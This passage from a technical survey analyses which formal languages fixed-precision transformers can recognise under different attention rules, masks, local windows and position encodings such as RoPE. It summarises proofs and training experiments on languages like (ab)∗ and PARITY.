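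The remark does not hold for deeper networks that keep the same mask. "Starts with b" is not L-trivial, yet two layers of sharp attention can recognise it with either order of addition. The first layer finds the position with nothing before it, and the second gives weight to that position only if it carries a b. At most one position has non-zero weight in the second layer, so the order of addition makes no difference. In the first layer, a head only has to detect whether any position comes before the current one, which works in both directions. To get the mirror-image bound for every depth, we would have to reverse the mask as well as the sum.

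### Conventions in the literature

Papers that all describe their models as having fixed or finite precision use different rules for arithmetic.

| Work | Order of addition | Result of overflow | Subtracts the largest score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cotterell | has no effect | ∞ | no |
| *A Compositional Theory* | left to right | not specified | no |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* | left to right | largest finite number | no |
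| Park and colleagues | left to right | ∞ | yes |
| Jerad and colleagues | not specified | ∞ | yes |

Park and colleagues break rounding ties by choosing the number whose last binary digit is 0, while Zhiyuan Li and colleagues choose the one closer to zero. Both rules round 2,049 to 2,048, so the denominator stops growing at the same value.

Subtracting the largest score from every score gives a stable softmax, in which the largest exponential is exactly 1. In half precision with left-to-right addition, the denominator can never exceed 2,048, because adding 1 or less to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048. The denominator therefore cannot overflow, and the highest-scoring position always has a weight of at least 1/2,048.

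Jerad and colleagues adopt the stable softmax and use Li and Cotterell's result that transformers without position encodings recognise exactly the LTL[P] languages. In the model for (ab)∗, every score is 0, so the stable softmax's subtraction of the largest score changes nothing and the model still works. The equivalence with LTL[P] therefore needs both the stable softmax and an assumption about how the sum rounds.

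The machine in *A Compositional Theory* cannot use a stable softmax directly, because it would have to know the largest score before reaching the end of the string. Fast attention software instead stores the largest score so far and rescales both totals whenever a larger one appears. The star-free bound should still hold with this change. The stored score can only increase, so under repeated input it eventually stops changing, and from then on the two totals follow the same kind of update as before. This extension is a deduction that does not appear in the paper.

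Another convention is to compute the whole sum exactly and then round once. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on transformers and circuits implicitly assumed this, although practical systems round after each addition. With a single rounding, the order of the terms has no effect, and a sum of ones keeps growing until it overflows, as Li and Cotterell's proof requires.

Hardware can also add numbers in a tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues mention this case but leave it for future work. In half precision, adding 65,536 ones from left to right gives 2,048. Adding them in a tree doubles the partial sums at each level without rounding error until the last step, where the total exceeds the largest finite number and becomes ∞. A head that gives all these positions a score of 0 would therefore assign each a weight of 1/2,048 with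 left-to-right addition and zero with a tree.

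## Hard attention, masking and local windows

The order of addition matters for soft attention because a head adds up many small weights. A head with unique hard attention reads only one position and gives it a weight of 1, so rounded sums and limited attention spans no longer matter. The head picks the earlier position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule, taking either the leftmost or the rightmost (most recent) of the tied positions.

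Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*) proved that hard-attention transformers with strict masking and no position encoding recognise exactly the star-free languages. Their model also allows heads that attend to later positions, but if the answer is read at the end of the string, strict future masking is enough to recognise every star-free language, with ties in attention score going to the rightmost position.

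Practical models don't use hard attention because its choice of position changes in jumps, which gives training no useful gradient. Yang et al. defend studying it as a stepping stone. Trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. They also fail to learn PARITY, which hard attention cannot recognise, although researchers have hand-built soft-attention transformers that compute it.

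### Finding the most recent match

The proof that hard attention recognises every star-free language works by compiling LTL[S] formulas into transformers. The feedforward network handles "and", "or" and "not" as before, so only the operator S needs a new construction.

The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position since. To check this, we can walk backwards from the current position and stop as soon as ψ is true or φ is false. The formula holds if and only if ψ is true where we stop.

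A rightmost head does this in one step. It scores positions 1 where ψ is true or φ is false and 0 elsewhere, and its value at each position is the truth value of ψ. If no position scores 1, the head reads the previous position, where ψ is false, and correctly returns 0. The table traces the head for b S a on the string acbab.

| | a | c | b | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
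| Position the head reads | none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| b S a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues also give a proof based on automata. The current value of a rewritable bit depends only on the last input that set it, so a hard-attention head that selects the rightmost match can find that input and copy its value. Cascades of rewritable bits can recognise every star-free language. Storing such a bit with soft attention required adding and subtracting large numbers in the right order, which a hard head doesn't need to do.

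The language of balanced brackets with depth at most 2 shows what this ability adds. Call a position a double if its symbol repeats the one before it. In this language, aa always raises the depth from 1 to 2, and bb always lowers it from 1 to 0. A non-empty string is therefore in the language if it meets these conditions:

- It starts with a and ends with b.
- Its doubles alternate between aa and bb, starting with aa.
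- Its last double, if it has any, is bb.

One layer can find the doubles by reading the previous symbol. The next layer looks up the most recent earlier double and marks an error if the current position is a double of the same kind, or if it is the first double and is bb. A third layer checks for errors. Yang and colleagues' program for this language is longer. It pairs off adjacent brackets and then checks that the remaining ones match, and some of its heads attend to later positions.

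### Why hard attention stays within the star-free languages

The upper bound for soft attention requires the numbers to come from a finite set. Hard attention meets this condition even in exact arithmetic, because each head copies one earlier vector instead of averaging several, and so produces only finitely many values.

Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and each layer has one head. Before the first layer, each position has one of two possible vectors. A layer's output at a position depends on the current vector there and the vector the head attends to, or the zero vector if there is nothing to attend to. There are at most 2 × 3 = 6 possible vectors after one layer, 6 × 7 = 42 after two and 42 × 43 = 1,806 after three, whatever the length of the string.

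We can therefore write one formula for each possible vector, as in the proof for soft attention. For a fixed query, the head returns the value v from a position with score s if two conditions hold. No earlier position has a score above s, and the most recent position with score s has the value v. The second condition is

(not "score is s") S ("score is s" and "value is v")

and this is where the translation needs S rather than P.

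The two translations can also preserve depth, so that a network with k layers of rightmost heads matches a formula with S nested k deep. Kousha Etessami and Thomas Wilke had already shown that deeper nesting always defines more languages. For example, a hard-attention transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise the strings over {a, b, c} that contain k + 1 a's in a row once every c is deleted, but one with k layers cannot, however wide it is.

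### What the leftmost rule loses

*Unique Hard Attention* changes only the rule for breaking ties. If every head attends to the leftmost of the tied positions, the transformer recognises exactly the LTL[P] languages, the same class that soft-attention transformers recognise in Li and Cotterell's model.

Reading the previous symbol is the simplest task that leftmost heads cannot do. A rightmost head does it by giving every position the same score, but a leftmost head with equal scores always reads position 1. Other scores don't help, because reading position n − 1 from every position n requires position 1 to be a match when n = 2, and it then remains the first match for every later n.

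In the logic, the leftmost match is a match with no earlier match, which P can express:

P("match" and not P "match" and "value is v")

For a given query, a leftmost head's output depends only on the order in which distinct vectors first appear, so later repeats don't affect it. With two possible vectors x and y, there are five such orders: nothing yet, x alone, y alone, x then y, and y then x. Reading more of the string can add new vectors to the end of the order but never remove or rearrange earlier ones, so a partially ordered automaton can track it.

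Rightmost heads, by contrast, can imitate leftmost ones in two steps. The first head marks every position that has an earlier match. The second attends to the only unmarked match, which is the first one.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers struggle with "flip-flop" strings, in which the symbol after a "read" instruction must equal the symbol after the most recent "write". Jerad and colleagues suggest that this is because, in their model, a rightmost head can find the most recent "write" directly, while leftmost and soft attention cannot. This is plausible but untested, since their paper is purely theoretical.

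Soft attention can approximate the rightmost rule if we change its scores. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) adds a tie-breaking term that makes one of the tied positions score higher than the rest. This term requires information about position, because two positions with the same vector always have the same score without a position encoding.

### Sharing the weight between ties

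Average hard attention divides the weight equally among all the positions with the highest score. Li and Cotterell proved in 2025 that, at fixed precision, it has the same expressive power as soft attention.

The proof of the upper bound needs a formula for "this position has the highest score". Since there are finitely many scores, the formula can handle each score s separately, stating that the position has score s and no earlier position scores higher. The weights still round to zero when too many positions tie, so the earlier argument about sums with a limited number of non-zero weights also applies here.

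The existing construction for Pψ works unchanged for the lower bound, because it already divides the weight equally between the highest-scoring positions. Average hard attention also avoids the construction's division of 0 by 0.

At fixed precision, average hard attention is strictly weaker than rightmost unique hard attention. With unlimited precision, it is strictly stronger, because an average over the whole string can represent an exact proportion that no single position contains.

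The equivalence with LTL[P] again assumes that the order of addition does not matter. The model that recognised (ab)∗ with left-to-right addition gave every position the same score, so it also recognises (ab)∗ with average hard attention.

### Letting a position attend to itself

Most transformers in use have this kind of masking, called non-strict. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with non-strict masking and unique hard attention can recognise exactly those star-free languages that are stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating a symbol immediately after itself never changes whether a string is in the language.

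A hard-attention transformer with non-strict masking cannot distinguish ba from bba. In the first layer, both b's in bba can attend only to b's, so they get the same vector as the single b in ba. A later position that attends to either of them gets the same result as it would in ba, and the same holds in every subsequent layer. The transformer therefore cannot recognise bbΣ∗ (the strings that start with bb) or (ab)∗. It can still recognise the strings that end with b, a language outside LTL[P].

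For soft attention, Li and Cotterell state that non-strict masking is strictly weaker than strict masking, and they also use bbΣ∗ as their example. This language is in LTL[P], because the following formula defines it:

P(b and P b and not P(P true))

The formula requires a b that has an earlier b and fewer than two positions before it, so this b must be at position 2.

In their proof, the input starts with bb. Under non-strict masking, position 1 attends only to itself. Position 2 attends to two identical vectors, so the weighted average of their values is the same as the value at position 1. The two b's therefore leave the first layer with identical vectors, and the same argument applies to every later layer. An automaton for bbΣ∗ must be in different states after the first b and after the second, so Li and Cotterell conclude that the transformer cannot recognise the language.

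This conclusion does not follow for soft attention. The two b's have identical vectors, but a later position can still detect how many there are from their share of the attention. With equal scores, the b's receive 1/2 of the weight at the a in ba and 2/3 at the a in bba.

A non-strict model can use this to recognise bbΣ∗. The construction is a deduction that does not appear in the paper:

1. A head gives every position a score of 0 and has the value 1 at each b. At the first position without a b, which may be the end-of-string symbol, its output is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of b's at the start. The string is in the language exactly when this output is above 1/2.
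2. The feedforward network labels each position without a b "high" if the output there is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise.
3. The model rejects if some "low" position has no "high" position before it. Attention can check this even when each position also attends to itself.

On babb, the outputs at the a and at the end are 1/2 and 3/5, and the model rejects because the first is low. On bbaa, the outputs at the two a's and the end are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model accepts because the first is high, even though the later ones are low. If the string starts with so many b's that the weights round to zero, the output is 0, as it is when there are no b's. Another head can distinguish these cases by checking whether any b has occurred.

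The theorem for soft attention therefore needs a different language to support it, if it holds at all. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers with each type of mask on bbΣ∗:

| Mask | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Non-strict | 95.8% | 74.4% |

A non-strict solution exists, so this gap comes from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can express. A strictly masked model can identify position 2 directly, whereas a non-strict one has to compare proportions at later positions. Putting a beginning-of-string symbol before the text removes much of the difficulty because the two b's no longer have identical vectors. The first b then has 1/2 of the weight at its own position, and the two b's together have 2/3 at the next.

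### Local windows

Attention compares pairs of positions, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the string's length. Local attention limits each position to the k positions just before it, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. Engineers adopted it to save computation, then found that it sometimes also improved the models. In 2026, Li and Cotterell proposed that this happens because local heads can recognise languages that global heads cannot.

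Their theorems use an operator Y≤k, which means "at one or more of the previous k positions". Y≤1 is the same as Y.

| Attention heads | Logic | A language the model recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | LTL[P] | Starts with b |
| Local only, window k | LTL[Y≤k] | Has a b among the last k symbols |
| Some global, some local | LTL[P, Y≤k] | Both of the above |

The proof for local heads follows the one for global heads but is easier, because each sum has at most k terms. With a window of one, the single position gets a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the head always copies from the previous position. *A Compositional Theory* later rederived the classes for local windows with its algebraic method.

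In a model with only local heads, each layer passes information at most k positions to the right, so with L layers the answer depends on at most the last kL symbols. With a window of one, these models recognise exactly the definite languages, in which membership depends only on a suffix of some fixed length. For example, the strings that end with b form a definite language, but those that start with b do not.

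### Why a window of one is the most expressive

A head with a larger window attends to more positions, but without a position encoding it cannot distinguish which of them came last. With a window of two, for example, the head gets the same mixture at the end of ababab…ab as at the end of ababab…aba, because every window away from the start contains one a and one b. Positions near the start differ from the rest, but each local layer carries that difference only two positions further, so it never reaches the end if the strings are long enough.

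Li and Cotterell generalise this to any k > 1 with the strings (abᵏ⁻¹)ʳa and (abᵏ⁻¹)ʳ. They prove that no formula of depth r in LTL[P, Y≤k] distinguishes these strings, so even with global heads the model cannot recognise "ends with a". A model with a window of one can recognise it with a single head.

The smaller window is as expressive as the larger one if we can add layers. For example, "ψ held at one of the previous three positions" is equivalent to "Y ψ or Y Y ψ or Y Y Y ψ", which takes three layers of one-step heads but only one layer with a window of three. With a fixed number of layers, the larger window may therefore be more expressive. Position encodings can remove this difference if they let a head identify the previous position within its window.

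### What hybrid attention gains

Global heads combined with local heads of window one give LTL[P,Y], which includes every locally testable language. Membership in such a language depends only on which blocks of some fixed length occur in the string and on how it starts and ends. One example is (ab)∗, which has this formula:

not P(a and Y a) and not P(b and not Y a) and not Y a

The first part forbids aa. The second requires an a directly before every b, which rules out bb and a b at the start. The third forbids an a at the end. In the transformer, a local head reads the previous symbol, the feedforward network marks errors, and a global head checks for any errors.

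The model still cannot recognise balanced brackets with depth at most 2. A local head can find the doubles aa and bb, but the model must then determine which double came last, and any number of ab's can separate that double from the current position.

Li and Cotterell show this with a pattern in the minimal automaton. A language is outside LTL[P,Y] exactly when its minimal automaton has two distinct states that can reach each other and the same non-empty string leads from each state back to itself. For the bracket language, these states are depth 0 and depth 1. The symbol a leads from the first to the second, b leads back, and ab leads from either state back to itself. Over a long run of ab's, the model's local heads cannot distinguish the two depths. The automaton for (ab)∗ lacks this pattern, because only repetitions of ab return it to its initial state and only repetitions of ba return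 it to the state after an a.

### Training on formal languages

Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers with a width of 64 and eight heads per layer. In the hybrid models, half the heads were local. Training strings had up to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500, with 512 strings at each length. They ran every configuration with five random seeds and three learning rates.

The table covers models without position encodings and gives the length up to which the best run made no errors. A value of 500 means the run made no errors at any test length, and 0 means it made errors even at the shortest.

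| Language | Local, k = 1 | Hybrid, k = 1 | Hybrid, k = 2 | Hybrid, k = 4 | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 500 | 500 | 334 | 85 | 74 |
| Ends with ab | 500 | 500 | 236 | 75 | 64 |
| Starts with a | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Contains a and later b | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| (ab)∗ | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 132 |
| Contains ab adjacent | 0 | 500 | 500 | 73 | 85 |
| {a, b, d}∗a{c, d}∗ | 0 | 114 | 455 | 84 | 100 |
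| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 0 | 126 | 174 | 104 | 320 |

The first six languages are in LTL[P,Y], and the hybrid models with a window of one were perfect on all of them. Local-only and global-only models were perfect only on the languages that they can recognise in theory. No model was perfect on the last two languages, which are outside LTL[P,Y].

Some failures barely lower accuracy. Hybrid models with a window of two had a mean accuracy of 99.7% on "ends with a". The proof that they fail uses strings that alternate between a and b to the end, and random test strings rarely end with a long alternating stretch. Longest perfect length detects such rare errors better than average accuracy does.

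The bracket results are harder to interpret. Li and Cotterell write that hybrid attention generalises best on the two languages outside LTL[P,Y], but a global-only model had the longest perfect length on brackets, 320. With rotary position encodings, which depend only on the distance between positions, a local-only model with a window of four was perfect on brackets up to length 500, although its five layers limit it to at most the last 20 symbols. No model with that limit can recognise the language, so the test strings cannot have contained errors that only more distant symbols would reveal. The test therefore provides little evidence for or against the theorem about brackets.

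### Training on natural language

Li and Cotterell also trained language models with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768) from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared global-only, local-only and hybrid attention for windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with three types of position encoding. All the models used strict masking.

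They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing between 50 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Hybrid attention with a window of one had the lowest perplexity with every type of position encoding, at 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5 points lower than global-only attention. Larger windows generally made the hybrid models worse, and models with the largest windows sometimes did no better than global-only ones.

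Local-only models sometimes beat global-only ones too, even though they cannot use distant text. Li and Cotterell suggest that WikiText-2 may depend more on short-range patterns than long-range ones. For local-only models, small windows worked better with learned position encodings, while larger windows tended to work better with rotary and sinusoidal encodings.

The theorems are only one possible explanation for the hybrid models' advantage. They concern models without position encodings on strings of unlimited length, whereas all the models in the experiment had position encodings and a maximum input length. A learned encoding gives each position its own vector, so a global head could in principle learn to find the previous token. A local head with a window of one does this from the start of training, which may help a lot on a small dataset. Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a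 sanity check and caution that larger models or longer training could change the results.

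## Position encodings

In the models described so far, all information about order comes from the mask. Most models in use also have a position encoding, which supplies numbers that depend on a symbol's position. An absolute encoding is a function p(n) of one position, and the model adds p(n) to the embedding of the symbol at position n. A relative encoding depends on two positions and changes the attention score between them.

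### Encodings as facts about positions

At fixed precision, each coordinate of p(n) takes values in the finite set F. Li and Cotterell (2025) use this to express an encoding in logic. For each coordinate and each value f, they add a basic statement that is true at position n exactly when that coordinate of p(n) equals f. Logicians call these statements numerical predicates because they depend only on the position, not on the symbol there. An absolute encoding gives unary predicates, which concern one position, and a relative encoding gives binary predicates, which concern two. The rest of the translation from transformer to formula is unchanged.

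LTL[P] with these extra statements is therefore an upper bound on what the model can recognise. Li and Cotterell state the result as an equivalence, but they prove only this direction and leave the converse for future work.

The languages a transformer can recognise depend partly on the information in its position encoding. Suppose one coordinate of the encoding is 1 at the square-numbered positions (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 elsewhere. Any fixed-precision format can represent this coordinate, because it takes only two values. A transformer can accept a string whenever the coordinate is 1 at the end-of-string position, without using attention. For a string of length N, that position is N + 1, so the transformer accepts exactly the strings of length 0, 3, 8, 15, 24 and so on.

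No finite automaton recognises this language. On a long run of a's, an automaton enters a cycle of states, so the lengths it accepts eventually repeat with a fixed period, but the gaps between the lengths above keep growing. If we instead flagged a set of positions that no program can list, the model would recognise an undecidable language.

The flag also shows why the semigroup method of *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* does not cover position encodings. The method requires each string to have the same effect on the network's state wherever it occurs, but with the flag, the string a has one effect at position 3 and another at position 4. The network still has finitely many states and inputs, but the method can no longer represent a by a single semigroup element. Nowak and colleagues suggest that later work could extend the method to certain finite or repeating encodings.

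### Which regular languages an absolute encoding can add

Arbitrary flags on positions add many non-regular languages but surprisingly few regular ones. *Monadic Second-Order Logic with Arbitrary Monadic Predicates* (Fijalkow and Paperman, 2017) studies the effect of adding such flags, as unary predicates, to a logic that defines the regular languages. One non-regular language this adds is the language in which a occurs at exactly the prime-numbered positions.

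If a formula uses predicates that depend only on position and defines a regular language L, we can replace those predicates with ultimately periodic ones and the formula will still define L. An ultimately periodic predicate repeats with a fixed period from some position onwards. To prove this result, we write a predicate as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with one bit for each position. The infinite strings that make the formula define L form a regular set. This set contains the original predicate's string, so it is not empty, and every non-empty regular set of infinite strings contains an ultimately periodic one.

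This has a consequence for transformers that is deduced here and does not appear in either paper. If a transformer recognises a regular language using an absolute encoding that does not depend on the string's length, then by the upper bound a formula with P and unary predicates defines that language, and we can make those predicates ultimately periodic. LTL[P] can already identify any fixed position near the start by counting the positions before it. For recognising regular languages, the encoding therefore adds only tests of whether a position leaves remainder r when divided by M, however elaborate the encoding is.

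The substitution theorem fails for binary predicates, so a relative encoding can add more expressive power. For example, an encoding that marks pairs of adjacent positions adds the operator Y to the logic. The argument also does not cover encodings such as n/N, which depend on the string's length and are not always representable in fixed precision.

### Rotating queries and keys

Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, are the usual encoding in current language models. RoPE does not change the embeddings. It rotates the queries and keys before attention compares them, by splitting each vector into pairs of coordinates and turning each pair through an angle proportional to the position. At position n, a pair (u, v) with angle θ becomes:

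(u cos nθ − v sin nθ, u sin nθ + v cos nθ)

The dot product of two vectors in a plane depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating the query by nθ and the key by mθ changes that angle by (n − m)θ. In exact arithmetic, position therefore affects the score only through the distance n − m.

Each pair has its own angle, and the list of angles is the schedule. The conventional schedule gives pair d the angle

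θ = β^(−2(d−1)/D)

where the base β is usually 10,000. The first pair turns by 1 radian per position and later pairs turn more slowly. With 64 coordinates, the last pair needs about 47,000 positions to complete a circle.

Jerad and colleagues divide schedules into periodic ones, in which the rotation of every pair repeats after some whole number of positions, and non-periodic ones, in which at least one pair's rotation never repeats. They use the same fixed-precision model as before, with a beginning-of-string symbol added at position 0.

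### Periodic schedules and remainders

A pair that turns by 1/M of a circle at each position returns to its starting point after M positions. But n and nθ eventually become too large for any fixed-precision format, so an implementation that multiplies first and rounds afterwards might never repeat. Jerad and colleagues therefore store the M rotations in a table and look up the right one using the remainder when n is divided by M. They point out that two published variants of RoPE already fit their definition. Simin Huo's variant stores a single period in a table, and Suyuchen Wang and colleagues' variant rounds the number of positions in each full turn to a whole number.

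Transformers with periodic RoPE have been proved to recognise exactly the languages definable in LTL[P,MOD]. This logic extends LTL[P] with a basic statement MOD(r, M) for every r and M, which is true at position n if n leaves remainder r when divided by M.

For the upper bound, suppose the pairs have periods 2 and 3, so the rotations jointly repeat every 6 positions. The rotated query at position n depends only on the original query and n mod 6, so a finite table can list every rotated query. Although RoPE works with distances, the formulas only have to refer to single positions. For example, n − m is even exactly when n and m are both even or both odd.

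For the lower bound, the construction sets some angles to 0 and uses those unrotated coordinates to compute P, "and", "or" and "not" as before. It then needs a way to compute MOD(r, M), and this is where the beginning-of-string symbol comes in. That symbol is always at position 0, so its key never turns and can serve as a fixed reference. One head gives it this score at position n, where C is a constant that we choose:

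C cos(2π(n − r)/M)

The beginning-of-string symbol's score reaches its maximum, C, exactly when MOD(r, M) is true. All other positions get a constant score halfway between C and the symbol's next highest possible score. The symbol therefore has the highest score when MOD(r, M) is true, and the other positions have the highest score when it is false. If C is large enough, the exponentials of the lower scores round to zero. The head's value is 1 at the beginning-of-string symbol and 0 elsewhere, so its output is the truth value of MOD(r, M).

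The table traces the head for MOD(1, 2), "this position is odd", on the string aaa. Here the constant score is 0.

| | Position 1 (a) | Position 2 (a) | Position 3 (a) | Position 4 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the beginning-of-string symbol | C | −C | C | −C |
| Score of the other earlier positions | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Position 1 needs separate treatment because only the beginning-of-string symbol comes before it, so that symbol always gets all the attention weight. This gives the right answer for MOD(1, 2) but the wrong one for MOD(0, 2). The construction therefore detects position 1 and writes in the answer, which we know in advance.

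Trained language models often put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Jerad and colleagues conjecture that sinks may partly serve to reveal a query's rotation, as in this construction, and note that Gemma 7B, a RoPE model, concentrates attention on its beginning-of-string token. However, the construction relies on a periodic schedule, and other explanations of attention sinks do not involve position.

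Sinusoidal encodings, which the original transformer used, add sines and cosines of nθ to the embedding. Jerad and colleagues prove that periodic sinusoidal encodings also give exactly LTL[P,MOD]. A feedforward network can read the remainder directly from the sines and cosines, so this step needs no attention head. The class of languages depends on whether the encoding repeats, not on whether it is absolute or relative.

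### Counting positions but not symbols

LTL[P,MOD] contains (aa)∗. Over the alphabet {a}, its formula is just MOD(1, 2), because a string has even length exactly when its end-of-string position is odd. The language (ab)∗ is also in the class. Over {a, b}, this formula defines it:

MOD(1, 2) and not P(a and MOD(0, 2)) and not P(b and MOD(1, 2))

The first part requires an even length. The other two forbid an a at an even position and a b at an odd position. The same method works for repetitions of any fixed non-empty string.

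PARITY remains outside the class. A test on positions is enough to check parity in a string made only of a's, where the number of a's so far equals the position, but in a string of a's and b's the position does not determine the number of b's.

Jerad and colleagues prove such exclusions by extending the test for partially ordered automata. A regular language is in LTL[P,MOD] exactly when, for some k, its minimal automaton never returns to a state it has left when it reads k symbols at a time. The table applies this test, though the application to "ends with b" is not from their paper.

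| Language | Star-free? | In LTL[P,MOD]? | Reading k symbols at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (aa)∗ | no | yes | With k = 2, aa leaves every state unchanged |
| (ab)∗ | yes | yes | With k = 2, each block either leaves the state unchanged or leads to permanent rejection |
| PARITY | no | no | For every k, a block with one b switches the state, and the same block switches it back |
| Contains ab adjacent, over {a, b, c} | yes | no | For every k, aᵏ leaves the initial state and cᵏ re-enters it |
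| Ends with b | yes | no | For every k, bᵏ leaves the initial state and aᵏ re-enters it |

Periodic encodings let a soft-attention model recognise (aa)∗, which unique hard attention cannot do without an encoding, but they do not let the model attend specifically to the previous symbol. LTL[P,MOD] and the star-free languages are therefore incomparable, meaning that each class contains a language the other lacks.

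The left-deterministic expressions for LTL[P] also apply here, except that the symbols each block allows can now depend on the position's remainder modulo M. To prove this, Jerad and colleagues use a technique from Luc Dartois and Charles Paperman's work on two-variable logic, tagging each symbol with its position's remainder. With M = 2, for example, the string abab becomes a₁b₀a₁b₀. This turns statements about remainders into statements about symbols in a larger alphabet, where the existing result on LTL[P] expressions applies.

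Modular tests help a model single out an earlier position if it also has a local window. In a window of two, the previous position and the one before it have opposite parity, so a head can use the parity of its own position to tell them apart. Li and Cotterell (2026) prove more generally that tests modulo any M ≥ k give a window of k the same expressive power as a window of one.

### Why conventional RoPE can look back only so far

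The first pair in the conventional schedule turns by 1 radian per position. A full circle is 2π radians and π is irrational, so the pair never returns exactly to its starting angle. Jerad and colleagues show that the sequence of rotations is still not periodic after we compute each one exactly and round it. The theorem for periodic schedules therefore does not apply.

These rotations can do something else, which is to pick out the position a fixed distance back. Federico Barbero and colleagues had found heads that do this in trained models. To look back k positions, a head turns its query by an extra −kθ, so that the score of position m at position n is:

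C cos((n − k − m)θ)

The target, m = n − k, has the highest possible score, C. A competitor t positions away from it scores C cos tθ. The head reads only the target if every competitor's score is low enough for its exponential to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this requires every competitor to score at least about 104 below the target.

Jerad and colleagues define the head's certified range as the largest L such that, on all strings of up to L symbols, the target has this lead at every position where a target exists. Within that range, the head computes "k positions ago" exactly. A head with k = 1, together with unrotated coordinates for P, lets the model compute every LTL[P,Y] formula on strings of up to L symbols.

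The range is limited because longer strings contain competitors whose rotation almost matches the target's. The table shows how large C must be for θ = 1 and a gap of 104. Its figures follow from the formula, assuming exact scores, and are not from the paper.

| Longest string | Closest competitor | 1 − cos t | C needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | t = 1 | 0.46 | 230 |
| 43 symbols | t = 25 | 0.0088 | 12,000 |
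| 332 symbols | t = 44 | 0.00016 | 660,000 |
| 709 symbols | t = 333 | 0.000039 | 2.7 million |
| 710 symbols | t = 710 | 0.0000000018 | 57 billion |

A step of 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full circles. The gap it leaves is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. Increasing C does not help, because it magnifies the rounding errors by the same factor.

For any length L, Jerad and colleagues can choose an angle, a scale and a number format that give a certified range of at least L. For any fixed format, however, the range is finite because there are only finitely many rounded rotations. In a long enough string, two positions share a rotation, so a head that should read the later position gives the earlier one an equal score.

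### What remains open for conventional RoPE

Jerad and colleagues do not characterise the languages that transformers with conventional RoPE recognise at all lengths. Two partial answers follow from the results above, but neither appears in their paper.

The first result is an upper bound. Under Li and Cotterell's assumption that the order of addition does not matter, every regular language that a fixed-precision transformer with conventional RoPE recognises is in LTL[P,MOD], which rules out PARITY and "ends with b". The model rotates each query and key separately and rounds the result, so each rotation depends on a single position and takes finitely many values. The argument about absolute encodings therefore applies here too.

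Conventional RoPE can also recognise some non-regular languages, if we allow it a few unrotated coordinates and round each rotation from its exact value. Let a head give the beginning-of-string symbol the score C cos n, give the first symbol of the string a score of 0, and exclude all other positions. The beginning-of-string symbol then gets more than half the weight when cos n is positive, apart from values too close to zero to survive rounding. From position 1 onwards, the signs of cos n are

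\+ − − − + + + − − − + + + + − − −

and they continue in runs of three with an occasional run of four. The pattern never becomes periodic, because π is irrational. A model that accepts when more than half the weight is on the beginning-of-string symbol at the end of the string therefore recognises a language that no finite automaton does.

Both the LTL[P,Y] result and this example need unrotated coordinates. Many models rotate every coordinate, and it is not known whether such a model can still compute all of LTL[P].

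### Training with periodic and conventional encodings

Jerad and colleagues trained models the same size as those in Li and Cotterell's local-attention experiments, again on strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. They ran each configuration 15 times. For the conventional encodings, they tried seven bases between 10⁻¹² and 10¹². RoPE rotated every coordinate in all these runs.

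The table gives the length up to which the best run made no errors. For the conventional encodings, the best run is chosen from all seven bases.

| Encoding | (aa)∗ | (ab)∗ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 96 |
| Periodic RoPE | 500 | 500 |
| Periodic sinusoidal | 41 | 44 |
| Conventional RoPE | 65 | 98 |
| Conventional sinusoidal | 90 | 70 |

Only periodic RoPE generalised perfectly. Jerad and colleagues had designed its schedule to target the period these languages need, so the experiment shows that a model can use the right period when given it, but not whether training would find it. A score of 41 on (aa)∗ means very little, because no string of length 41 is in the language, so a model that rejects every string is correct at that length.

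Periodic sinusoidal encodings failed on both languages, with 50% accuracy, although they have the same expressive power as periodic RoPE according to the theorem. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers may overwrite the sines and cosines, which share a vector with everything else the model computes, whereas RoPE applies its rotations in every layer. They did not test this explanation.

They also compared conventional RoPE with no encoding on three languages that require looking back, remembering distant symbols, or both. This table gives the longest perfect length, averaged over the 15 runs.

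| Language | No encoding | RoPE, usual base of 10,000 | RoPE, range over the seven bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 50.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 to 99.8 |
| Starts with a | 470.5 | 146.9 | 146.9 to 402.9 |
| Contains ab adjacent | 92.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 to 61.9 |

On "ends with a", which requires only the previous symbol, RoPE did better than no encoding at six of the seven bases. On average it never came close to length 500, which fits the model being able to look back one symbol only in inputs up to some length. On "starts with a", RoPE did worse at every base. A model without an encoding treats distant and nearby symbols alike, but a model that rotates all its coordinates has none in which it can do this.

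Recognising "contains ab adjacent" requires both attending to the previous symbol and long-range memory. RoPE did worse at every base on this language too, so its help with the previous symbol did not make up for the harm to long-range memory. Jerad and colleagues expect that leaving some coordinates or layers unrotated would work better, but they did not train such models.

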